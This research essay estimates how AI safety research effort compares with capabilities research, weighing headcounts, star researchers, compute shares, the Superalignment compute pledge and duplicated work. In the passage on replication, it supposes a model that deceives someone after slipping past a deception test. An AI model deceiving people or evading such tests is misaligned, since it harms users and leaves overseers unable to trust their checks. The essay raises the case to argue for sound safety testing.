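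*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety fellowships in 2026. Many of these programs are selective, accepting fewer than 3% of applicants, but that rate doesn't measure how good the applicants are. If a third of the fellows took junior technical safety jobs, they would more than double McAleese's count of about 600. If 150 of the existing 600 could supervise, the number of juniors per supervisor would rise from three to more than seven, and output would almost certainly grow more slowly than headcount.

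Training also delays output, because a senior researcher who spends half the week supervising gets less done this year and the benefit appears later in other people's work. The effects of losing a teacher may take just as long to appear. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a study by Gofman and Jin which found that when technology firms hired AI professors away, the students left behind founded fewer startups. This suggests that students lose something when a senior person leaves, although startups aren't research output.

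### What collaborators lose

It is hard to measure how much senior researchers help their colleagues, because good researchers seek each other out. Sudden deaths offer a way around this problem because researchers don't anticipate them when choosing collaborators. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly at age 67 or younger while still active in research.

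The researchers followed 5,267 of the stars' coauthors on the faculties of US medical schools. They matched 96% of these coauthors to a scientist with a similar career whose own eminent coauthor had not died, and compared the two groups' output before and after the death. They measured output in papers per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

After a star's death, coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors could draw on the star's last ideas for a while, and that many would not feel the loss until their next grant application.

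Most of the coauthors weren't working with the star at the time. On average, a pair had written just under three papers together, the last about nine years earlier. When the star had ties to the committees that review federal grants, coauthors lost no more than others did, which counts against the idea that stars mainly bring in money. Coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's lost more, as did coauthors of the most cited stars, so the main loss seems to be a source of ideas.

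Each star had 47 coauthors in the data, so a 5 to 8% drop in their output adds up to roughly what 2.4 to 3.8 coauthors would normally produce. At the time of the star's death, coauthors had published 88 articles on average and stars about 140, so on a crude count the coauthors' combined loss was 1.5 to 2.4 times the star's own output. The true ratio is probably lower, because several coauthors can lose the same joint paper. The study covers faculty colleagues rather than current students, so any loss of training would be additional.

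Losing a star researcher can hurt collaborators without hurting the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the subfields of 452 life scientists who died prematurely. Collaborators published much less in those subfields afterward, but the number of papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and the additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A dominant researcher may raise collaborators' output while discouraging outsiders with different ideas. We don't know whether this happens in AI safety, but the possibility is a reason not to count the full increase in collaborators' output as a star's contribution to the field.

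### A research lead changes labs

Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and, as Nolan recounts, criticized OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His move would not have changed a count of safety researchers across the field. Its effect on the teams he left and joined depends on how much of their work he directed.

Two imaginary teams have 20 people each. One has a lead whose taste is 3.7, and everyone else has a taste of 1. A team's output is its size multiplied by its taste. If the lead moves to the same role on the other team, the first team's headcount falls by 5% and the second's rises by 5%.

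| Share of experiments the lead chooses | Old team's output | New team's output | Both teams together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as everyone else | −16% | +19% | no change |
| Half | −60% | +147% | +2% |
| All | −74% | +289% | +3% |

The old team would lose less if it found a good successor. If someone at the 95th percentile, whose taste is about 2, chose half of the experiments, the team's output would fall by 39% instead of 60%. The new team would gain less if it already had a strong lead, and in that case the two teams' combined output could fall.

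Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. When one of them changes labs, the new lab may avoid paying for some of those experiments, while the old lab still has the results.

Former colleagues may lose less when a lead changes employers than when one dies. In the life sciences, the loss after a death depended more on closeness in ideas than on working in the same place, so a lead who keeps publishing can go on helping the old team. But publishing often drops after a move into industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that the paper output of AI researchers who left a university for industry had fallen by about 65% after three years, relative to that of academics who changed universities. Leike moved between companies, so that figure doesn't apply directly to him, but it shows how much a change of employer can affect what outsiders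 get to read.

A headcount based on payroll can include people as full-time researchers when they are doing no research. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some departing staff to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they draw their normal salaries without working.

One departure matters much less to the field as a whole. Suppose a lead who had chosen half of a 20-person team's experiments left safety for capabilities, and everyone else among the 600 had median taste. The safety headcount would fall by 0.2% and safety output by about 4%. The fall in output is more than 25 times the fall in headcount, but it is still far smaller than the uncertainty in the headcount itself. It would take many departures in the same direction to change a comparison between the two fields.

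## Compute and researchers as joint inputs

Most AI research consists of experiments on expensive chips, which a headcount leaves out. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from training a final model or serving customers. A research lead who moves to another lab also gets a different compute budget. Two equally large and skilled teams can achieve very different amounts if one has far more research compute.

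How different depends on how well people can make up for missing compute. A team that is short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run, run smaller ones and stop the hopeless ones early. At some point, though, it has to find out whether an idea works. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function, which combines research compute K and labor L into a single quantity of research effort:

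F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is below 1, compute and labor are complements, and a shortage of either limits the other's contribution. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines the result. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

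F measures research effort, which predicts output imperfectly. The formula treats all researchers as equally good, and doubling effort at a given time less than doubles progress, so models of research usually raise F to a power λ of at most 1.

### A team with a tenth of the compute

Suppose compute and labor have equal weights. Team A has 100 units of each, while Team B has 100 units of labor and only 10 of compute. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2KL/(K + L), which gives 100 for Team A and about 18 for Team B. At σ = 2 it becomes the square of the average of √K and √L, which gives about 43 for Team B.

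| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Team B | 18 | 32 | 43 |
| Team B with twice the staff | 19 (+5%) | 45 (+41%) | 75 (+73%) |
| Team B with twice the compute | 33 (+83%) | 45 (+41%) | 52 (+21%) |

By headcount, the two teams would be equal in every column. At σ = 0.5, Team B's effort would stay below 20 no matter how many people it hired. Because the weights are equal, a team with 10 people, a tenth of Team B's staff, and 100 units of compute would match Team B's effort at any σ.

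Doubling both inputs doubles effort, so effort per person depends only on compute per person. Compute per person therefore explains part of the productivity ratio, which can't be measured by a census of researchers. If researchers in both fields have the same amount of compute each and need it equally, leaving compute out doesn't distort the comparison.

Headcounts that omit compute can be especially misleading about trends. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that for a lab that minimizes its costs, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose that share applies to a field whose headcount grows by 35% a year while its compute triples. Its research effort then grows by about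 130% a year, and the additional researchers account for only an eighth of that growth, measured in logarithms. The headcount growth rates, 21% a year for safety and 30 to 40% for capabilities, leave out compute's contribution.

### Estimating σ from what labs buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 firm-years of data, one for each company in each year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A lab that minimizes its costs will buy compute and hire people until the last dollar spent on either adds equally to research effort. From that condition they derived the equation

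ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of human staff, w their wage and r the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the lab raises its compute per employee by σ%. The slope of a line fitted to the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

The equation leaves out the growth of frontier models. An experiment that was close to the frontier in 2018 would be a toy today, so the same amount of compute may be worth less to a researcher than it used to be. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This adds a term for training compute:

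ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln(K_train) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, using different versions of their model and different data. The version with raw compute gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. The version with near-frontier experiments gave σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

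| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar to the main ones. That seems generous for the 0.89 estimate, which falls on the other side of 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. But 0.89 is too close to 1 to show which of the two compute and researchers are, and the 1.49 estimate is also statistically compatible with 1.

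The two versions give different results because two prices moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and labs bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could substitute for people. But frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. Labs didn't replace experiments with people, and wages fell as a share of their costs, as happens when a firm needs both inputs together.

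Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ if the raw-compute version is right, but it changes σ completely. This would be stronger evidence for the other version if they had measured research compute directly. They had no yearly figures, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report in The Information about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments per lab never changes, and training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. The value of σ then depends only on whether headcount moved with relative prices when training compute is held fixed, and it hardly did. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

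Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies a ratio of nine to one for OpenAI in 2024, not one to three, and Epoch AI finds that the ratio differs between companies. A wrong ratio or a difference between companies would not by itself bias σ, because the equations allow for lasting differences between companies, but a change in the ratio over time would.

The staff figures are total headcounts, so the method also depends on researchers having stayed a constant share of employees. If the labs have been adding salespeople faster than researchers, compute per researcher rose faster than compute per employee, and the raw-compute version underestimates σ. The equations also treat all staff as identical, though researchers differ greatly. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

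For Team B, a σ of 2.58 gives an effort of 46, and a σ of zero gives 10. The best available data therefore can't determine whether a team with a tenth of the compute is worth nearly half as much as a fully equipped team or only a tenth as much.

### Doubts about the formula

Most of the debate about σ is over whether AI systems that do AI research could greatly speed up progress without more chips. If σ is below 1, the speedup is limited even with unlimited labor. With equal weights on labor and compute, progress could be at most 2 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 6 times at 0.71 and 32 times at 0.83. Skeptics have used an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing.

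Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists reasons to distrust applying economists' estimates of σ to AI research. Economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, so their estimates are a poor guide to what happens when it changes a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers better or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. A lab short of compute might similarly switch to questions that small experiments can answer.

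Forethought also objects to the structure of the formula. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however plentiful the other is. But a lab needs only one successful route to a better model, and some routes, such as better prompts or better tools around the model, use little compute. Forethought guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. This guess rests largely on the author's judgment, after talking with researchers, that a ceiling much below 30 is implausible. Forethought grants that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

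The objection about extrapolation is weaker for comparisons between existing teams, whose compute per person may differ by a factor of ten or a hundred but not by a million. But even a factor of ten is well outside the range of most estimates. The possibility of changing methods matters more here, because it suggests that σ depends on how long a team has had to adapt. A group that has always worked with a few chips has probably chosen problems that suit them, and would lose less than a group whose budget disappeared last month.

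Forethought and the skeptics disagree most directly about near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, but not more at the frontier, since the frontier moves too. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total compute supply. This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough, since some gains grow with scale.

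Researchers who run these experiments tend to see compute as the bottleneck. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They considered a company with 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. They estimated that this 900-fold increase in labor would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

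Those answers can be turned into rough values of σ. With equal weights and no penalty for working in parallel, 900 times the labor makes progress 2 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 20 times as fast at σ = 0.93. At Whitfill and Wu's 2.58, it would be about 300 times as fast. The interviewees' estimates therefore all imply that compute and labor are complements, though perhaps only weakly. There were only five interviewees, all from the interviewers' professional networks, and they stressed how unsure they were.

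The researchers' reasons are more informative than their numbers. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Several noted that coding time limits small experiments while compute limits large ones, so extra staff would mostly help with the small ones. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models, although it works on their larger successors. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* and similarly cautioned that compute bottlenecks could keep faster work on individual tasks from speeding up whole projects.

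### What past innovations needed

Published papers offer another way to find out how much compute capabilities research takes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training, that were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used for the original paper's experiments and recorded the hardware.

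About half of the 36 innovations took no more computation to develop than training GPT-2 did in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The experiments for the Transformer ran on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check the results without training a model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many machines, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

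However, excluding the nine, the computation behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a typical innovation roughly doubled annually. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s.

This growth is still slower than the 4- to 5-fold annual growth in frontier models' training compute that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Relative to the frontier, the experiments behind a typical innovation therefore shrank by 40 to 50% a year. That is hard to reconcile with the view that research effort depends strictly on near-frontier experiments. It fits better with researchers learning to draw conclusions from relatively smaller ones.

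Barnett's figures underestimate how much compute capabilities research takes. They exclude failed experiments and most of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a much larger model. Researchers invented the Transformer using eight chips, but most of its advantage became clear only with far more. The figures also exclude closed labs' secret methods and everything after pretraining, where labs now spend much more than they used to. They do show that a small team can have an important idea without a large compute budget, though the team may need one to prove to a company that the idea is worth adopting.

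### Kinds of safety research

Safety research may need less compute per person than capabilities research, but the amount varies greatly with the kind of work. Mathematical theory and analysis of how AI systems might cause harm need almost none. Researchers who test a finished model for dangerous behavior, or study what goes on inside it, have to run the model many times, but its developer has already trained it. Training a model to behave better takes more compute. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, used a small fraction of compute and was limited more by talent, though that was before labs greatly expanded this stage. Safety research that changes how a large model is pretrained, or checks whether a safety method keeps working as models grow, needs the most compute, about as much as similar capabilities research.

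This ordering is based on what the experiments involve, not on measurements. In the formula, the differences appear mainly in γ, the weight on compute. If γ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, with σ = 0.5, Team B would reach 53% of Team A's effort instead of 18%. Without chips, a pretraining group could do almost no work, though a theory group of the same size may have everything it needs.

Some safety work may also need little compute because researchers lack methods that could use more. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, argues that the field needs productive ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to the user's intent, and isn't just waiting for one clever idea. Capabilities researchers can already turn more compute into better capabilities dependably by training larger models on more data. Where safety researchers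 have no such method, more chips would achieve little, and comparing compute budgets would mislead as badly as comparing headcounts.

### What safety teams get

Companies rarely disclose how much compute their safety researchers use. In September 2026, however, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

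Interpreting the 6% also requires the share of researchers who work on safety. If that were 6% too, safety and capabilities researchers would have equal compute per person. If it were 14%, the earlier illustrative figure for four companies combined, each safety researcher would have about 39% as much compute as a capabilities researcher. With equal weights, that would reduce effort per person to 56% of the capabilities level at σ = 0.5 and to 66% at σ = 2, so the uncertainty about σ hardly matters for a gap of this size.

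One week may not be typical, since a single large training experiment could shift the percentages. The percentages also depend on what counts as safety work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes another large use of compute for safety. Monitoring makes a system safer, but running it is operational work, like the daily work of a trust-and-safety team, rather than research. Including it in the total would make safety research appear to have far more compute than it does.

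Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours and type of work for every job on their chips, and publish totals that separate capabilities research from other research. They warn that companies could exploit loopholes in the basic scheme, and suggest additional audits. Until companies publish such figures, modelers have to guess. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a lab devotes 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to capabilities research and 45% to customers. Safety would then get 9% of research compute, 1.5 times its share in Anthropic's snapshot.

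A promised compute budget is also a poor guide to what a team receives. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, but disbanded it less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips, and one source said the shortage prevented its more ambitious projects. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to that team.

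The wording was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. "Secured to date" also fixed the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, that amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

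The team had about 25 people when it was disbanded, and its headcount would have been the same whether or not they got their chips. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, so a team's capacity could change much faster than its staff. Kahn's sources also said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the team's two leaders, was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. When he stopped working at the company in late 2023, the team lost a senior researcher and, according to most of the sources, some of its access to chips. One source disagreed, saying the compute problems had existed from the start.

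### 600 researchers, unequally equipped

The largest gaps are probably between the companies and everyone else. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explains in *Compute Cluster* that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, which many researchers outside industry can't afford to run. It offers them free use of a cluster of 80 A100 chips. By Barnett's measure, that equals about 25 H100s, three times the hardware that sufficed for half of the pretraining innovations he studied. But many projects share the cluster, and the amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has roughly doubled each year.

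Only about 85 of the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's count work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Suppose those 85 each have 39% as much compute as a capabilities researcher, and the other 515 have 1% each. Both percentages are illustrative, and the second is probably too low for some government teams. The table shows how many researchers, each with as much compute as a capabilities researcher, would supply the same effort as the 600.

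| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute has a weight of 0.5 | 58 | 212 |
| Compute has a weight of 0.1 | 121 | 505 |

If safety research needs little compute and people can largely make up for a shortage of it, the headcount overstates the field's effort by less than a fifth, which is less than the uncertainty in the count. If safety research depends on compute as much as capabilities research does, and people and compute are complements, the headcount overstates the effort by a factor of ten. In that case, the 85 people at the three companies supply more than four-fifths of the field's effort, and hiring another hundred researchers elsewhere would add less than moving four researchers into the companies and giving them a proportionate share of chips.

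## Repeated and abandoned work

A skilled and well-equipped researcher can still spend a year on an idea that another team has already tried. Suppose a field has m equally good ideas and n teams, and each team picks one idea at random. One team misses a particular idea with probability 1 − 1/m, so all n teams miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^n, which is close to e^(−n/m) when m is large. On average, then:

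ideas covered ≈ m(1 − e^(−n/m))

With 100 ideas, 100 teams cover about 63 and 200 teams about 87. Doubling the field adds only 24 ideas, because most of the new teams choose something that another team is already trying. Ten teams hardly overlap and cover between 9 and 10 ideas. If safety had 10 teams and capabilities 200, and each field had its own 100 ideas, capabilities would have 20 times as many teams but cover only about 9 times as many ideas.

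That shrinkage disappears if the larger field also has 20 times as many ideas worth trying, because both fields then cover the same share. Random choice is also a simplification. Teams read each other's papers and avoid obvious overlaps, which raises coverage, but they also follow fashion, which lowers it. If half of 100 teams pick at random from the ten most fashionable ideas and the rest pick at random from the other 90, the teams cover about 48 ideas in total instead of 63. If nine-tenths of the teams pick from the fashionable ten, the total falls below 20.

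### A penalty for working at the same time

Economists usually represent this kind of loss with an exponent. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many models of the time wrongly predicted faster growth whenever an economy did more research. His alternative includes the parallelization penalty λ, which is at most 1:

research output ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. At λ = 0.5, they produce 41% more, and a 30-to-1 headcount ratio becomes an output ratio of about 5.5 to 1. At λ = 0.8, the output ratio is about 15 to 1. A λ below 1 therefore makes the output gap between capabilities and safety narrower than the headcounts suggest, though unequal compute may make it wider.

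Trends shrink in the same way. If safety headcount grows by 21% a year and capabilities headcount by 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls by about 10% a year. At λ = 0.5, safety output relative to capabilities output also falls, but only by about 5% a year.

There is no good estimate of λ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu include it in their model, but it cancels out of the equation they used to estimate how well compute replaces labor, so their results can't be used to estimate λ. The coverage formula gives a rough approximation. If there are x teams per idea, adding 1% more teams raises coverage by x/(e^x − 1) percent, and that number corresponds to λ.

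| Teams per idea | Teams with at least one rival on the same idea | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 1.26 | 72% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.31 |

Duplication alone would lower λ to 0.5 only if nearly three-quarters of teams had a rival working on the same idea.

### How often researchers repeat each other

The sociologist Robert Merton thought researchers constantly repeated each other's discoveries. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that there are thousands of recorded cases in which people made similar discoveries independently. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. Two years earlier, he had hypothesized that all discoveries "are in principle multiples", even those that only one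 person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Merton noted that the theory was itself an example, since people had been rediscovering it for centuries.

Lists of famous coincidences, such as Newton and Leibniz both inventing calculus, show that duplication happens but not how often. Duplication can be counted in structural biology because journals require researchers to upload a protein's structure to a shared database before publication, where it stays hidden for a few months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the upload dates to find teams that had finished the same structure without seeing each other's results. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

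Other methods give similar or lower figures. *How common is independent discovery?*, from New Things Under the Sun, reviews several of them, including a 1966 survey in which 1.2% of scientists said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, someone else would finish first on about 2.5% of projects. Disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of US patent applications. The review gives 2 to 3% as a plausible rate for academic papers.

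With 5% of teams facing a rival, the implied λ is 0.98, so duplication would barely affect a comparison of headcounts. But the 5% covers only races in which both teams finished. Hill and Stein point out that researchers often abandon a project after losing a race, and these abandoned projects don't appear in publication records. Scientists, however, overestimate duplication. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey estimated a 27% risk of losing a race in the time between submission and publication, while the actual rate was about 3%.

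Duplication is also more common for important ideas. New Things Under the Sun reports that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. It estimates that if one team drops an ordinary idea, someone else has a 33 to 46% chance of publishing it within twenty years. For an important idea with a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, that chance rises to 88%. If a few ideas account for most of a field's progress, as seems true of capabilities research, duplication is concentrated on the most valuable ideas. A λ based on the value of ideas would then be lower than one based on their number, though nobody knows by how much.

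Competition may also reduce the quality of the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) presents a model in which the most promising projects attract the most teams, and those teams rush to avoid losing. Its evidence from structural biology suggests that this does lead to worse research. Adding researchers to a popular problem may therefore lower the quality of everyone's results, an effect the coverage formula leaves out.

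### Duplication in AI research

There are examples of duplicated work in AI but no comparable count. In *Position*, their case for publishing failed experiments, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) cite GoogLeNet and VGG, two influential image-recognition networks that separate groups developed in parallel. They argue that so many people work in machine learning that such overlap is unavoidable even in narrow specialties. By 2023, researchers were publishing more than 4,000 AI papers a month, and that number was doubling roughly every 23 months.

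Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography that researchers submitted three hours and 18 minutes apart in 2026. An MIT student wrote one, and two California professors wrote the other. The student and one of the professors had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, and the student and the professors had separately given it to the same OpenAI model. The model's first proposal to the professors matched a construction that another group had published earlier that year. Widely used AI tools could make duplication more common than the older figures suggest, because separate runs of the same system tend to produce similar results.

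There are also indirect signs of crowding. *More of the same?* (2026) finds that papers in eight scientific fields increasingly resemble earlier papers on the same topic, though similar text doesn't prove that anyone repeated an experiment. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that in most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI methods than among those that don't. The papers using AI are mostly by scientists applying it in their own disciplines, so the result is only loosely relevant to people who study AI itself.

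### Secret labs and popular topics

For capabilities, secrecy probably matters more than how often teams happen to choose the same idea. Suppose four companies each have 50 teams, every team picks one of the same 100 ideas at random, and no company shares its results. Together they cover about 87 ideas, but each company covers only about 39 and can build only those into its models. The best model therefore benefits from about as many ideas as 50 teams could cover, even though 200 teams did the work. If 50 safety teams chose among 100 safety ideas in the same way and published everything, they would also cover about 39, and all four companies could use them. Capabilities teams would outnumber safety teams 4 to 1, yet each company could use about as many safety ideas as capabilities ideas.

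In practice, secrets leak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list several ways companies learn from a leader, including publications, rumors, studying how a rival's model behaves, and training on its answers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models for such training. Just knowing that something is possible can save a competitor much of the search. *model capabilities and four minute mile*, a commentator's essay, notes how quickly other companies followed OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It attributes the small gaps between leading models partly to a shared pool of ideas. However, how quickly companies catch up doesn't show how much of the work each had to repeat.

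Isolation can also send researchers in different directions. New Things Under the Sun describes how the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Citations between the two sides fell by 85%, and their research topics grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties, and when contact resumed, one American found that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on problems like one that had stumped him for twenty years. AI companies are less likely to diverge in this way, because they compete for the same customers on the same benchmarks and hire each other's staff. Some of their secret work probably still differs, so treating four companies as four copies of one would overstate the duplication.

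*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post based partly on conversations with current and former staff, concludes that the leading AI companies also keep some of their safety research internal. Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, while Leo Gao, a current researcher there, said that it publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both may be right, since French-Owen was describing work focused mainly on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. The post suggests that lack of time and modest results explain much of why research goes unpublished. As a result, each company may need its own team for the same problem, and outside researchers have to guess what the companies have already done.

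Published safety research can cluster on popular topics. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls sparse autoencoders "the hot topic" of one branch of interpretability research for a year and a half. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network that researchers train on a model's internal activity to try to break it down into features that people can understand. Although SAEs were popular, relatively few studies had rigorously compared them with simpler methods to see whether they were worth using.

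### When repetition is useful

Merton objected to calling such overlap "wasteful duplication". A discovery looks inevitable once several people have made it, even though nobody knows how many others tried and failed. If a funder cuts the number of teams working on a hard problem to one, the discovery may not happen. Suppose each team independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five teams and 89% with ten, but the twentieth team adds only 0.3 percentage points. Merton wanted to find the point at which another team is no longer worth its cost, and conceded that he had barely formulated the problem.

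This also changes the coverage formula. If each team has only a one-in-five chance of making its idea work, the field solves about m(1 − e^(−n/5m)) problems. With 100 problems, 100 teams solve about 18 and 200 teams about 33, so doubling the teams raises output by 82%, compared with 37% when every attempt succeeds. Duplication is therefore a smaller problem in fields with hard questions, and safety research may well be one of them.

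A second discovery also helps other scientists notice and trust the first. Merton observed that researchers often overlook a published finding until someone makes it again. Agreement makes a fluke less likely, though people have independently made the same mistake. In Hill and Stein's races, the losing paper still received 44% of the pair's citations. Teams that lost a race at an earlier stage often added new structures or more analysis before publishing, so part of their work was original.

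Replication matters especially for safety claims. The next large experiment will probably expose an engineer's mistaken belief that a new training method saves computation, but a company that wrongly believes a test can detect deception in its models may not find out until a model has deceived someone. The coverage formula gives no credit for repeating such a test, because the repetition covers no new idea. This is a shortcoming of the formula and a good reason not to deduct all repeated work from the count of safety research.

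### What most research compute buys

Researchers also abandon much of what they start. The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for a small part of AI companies' spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the share for three companies by matching each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

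| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The shares are approximate. Epoch AI based the OpenAI total on press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, and falls to about 12% without it. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up half of the spending at any of the three companies.

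The rest went on experiments at various scales, unreleased models, basic research, and synthetic data (training material generated by AI systems). Much of this contributes to the final model. Synthetic data can be used to train it directly, and smaller runs can show whether a design will keep working at larger scale before the company commits tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to it. Experiments that rule out bad designs also save money. Some of the spending is wasted when chips sit idle between experiments or jobs crash. No public source divides the remaining 77 to 90% between useful exploration and waste.

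Exploration also complicates comparisons between companies. A company that copies a leader can skip many failed experiments, so it will appear to get more from each researcher and each chip. It should also be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's high share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

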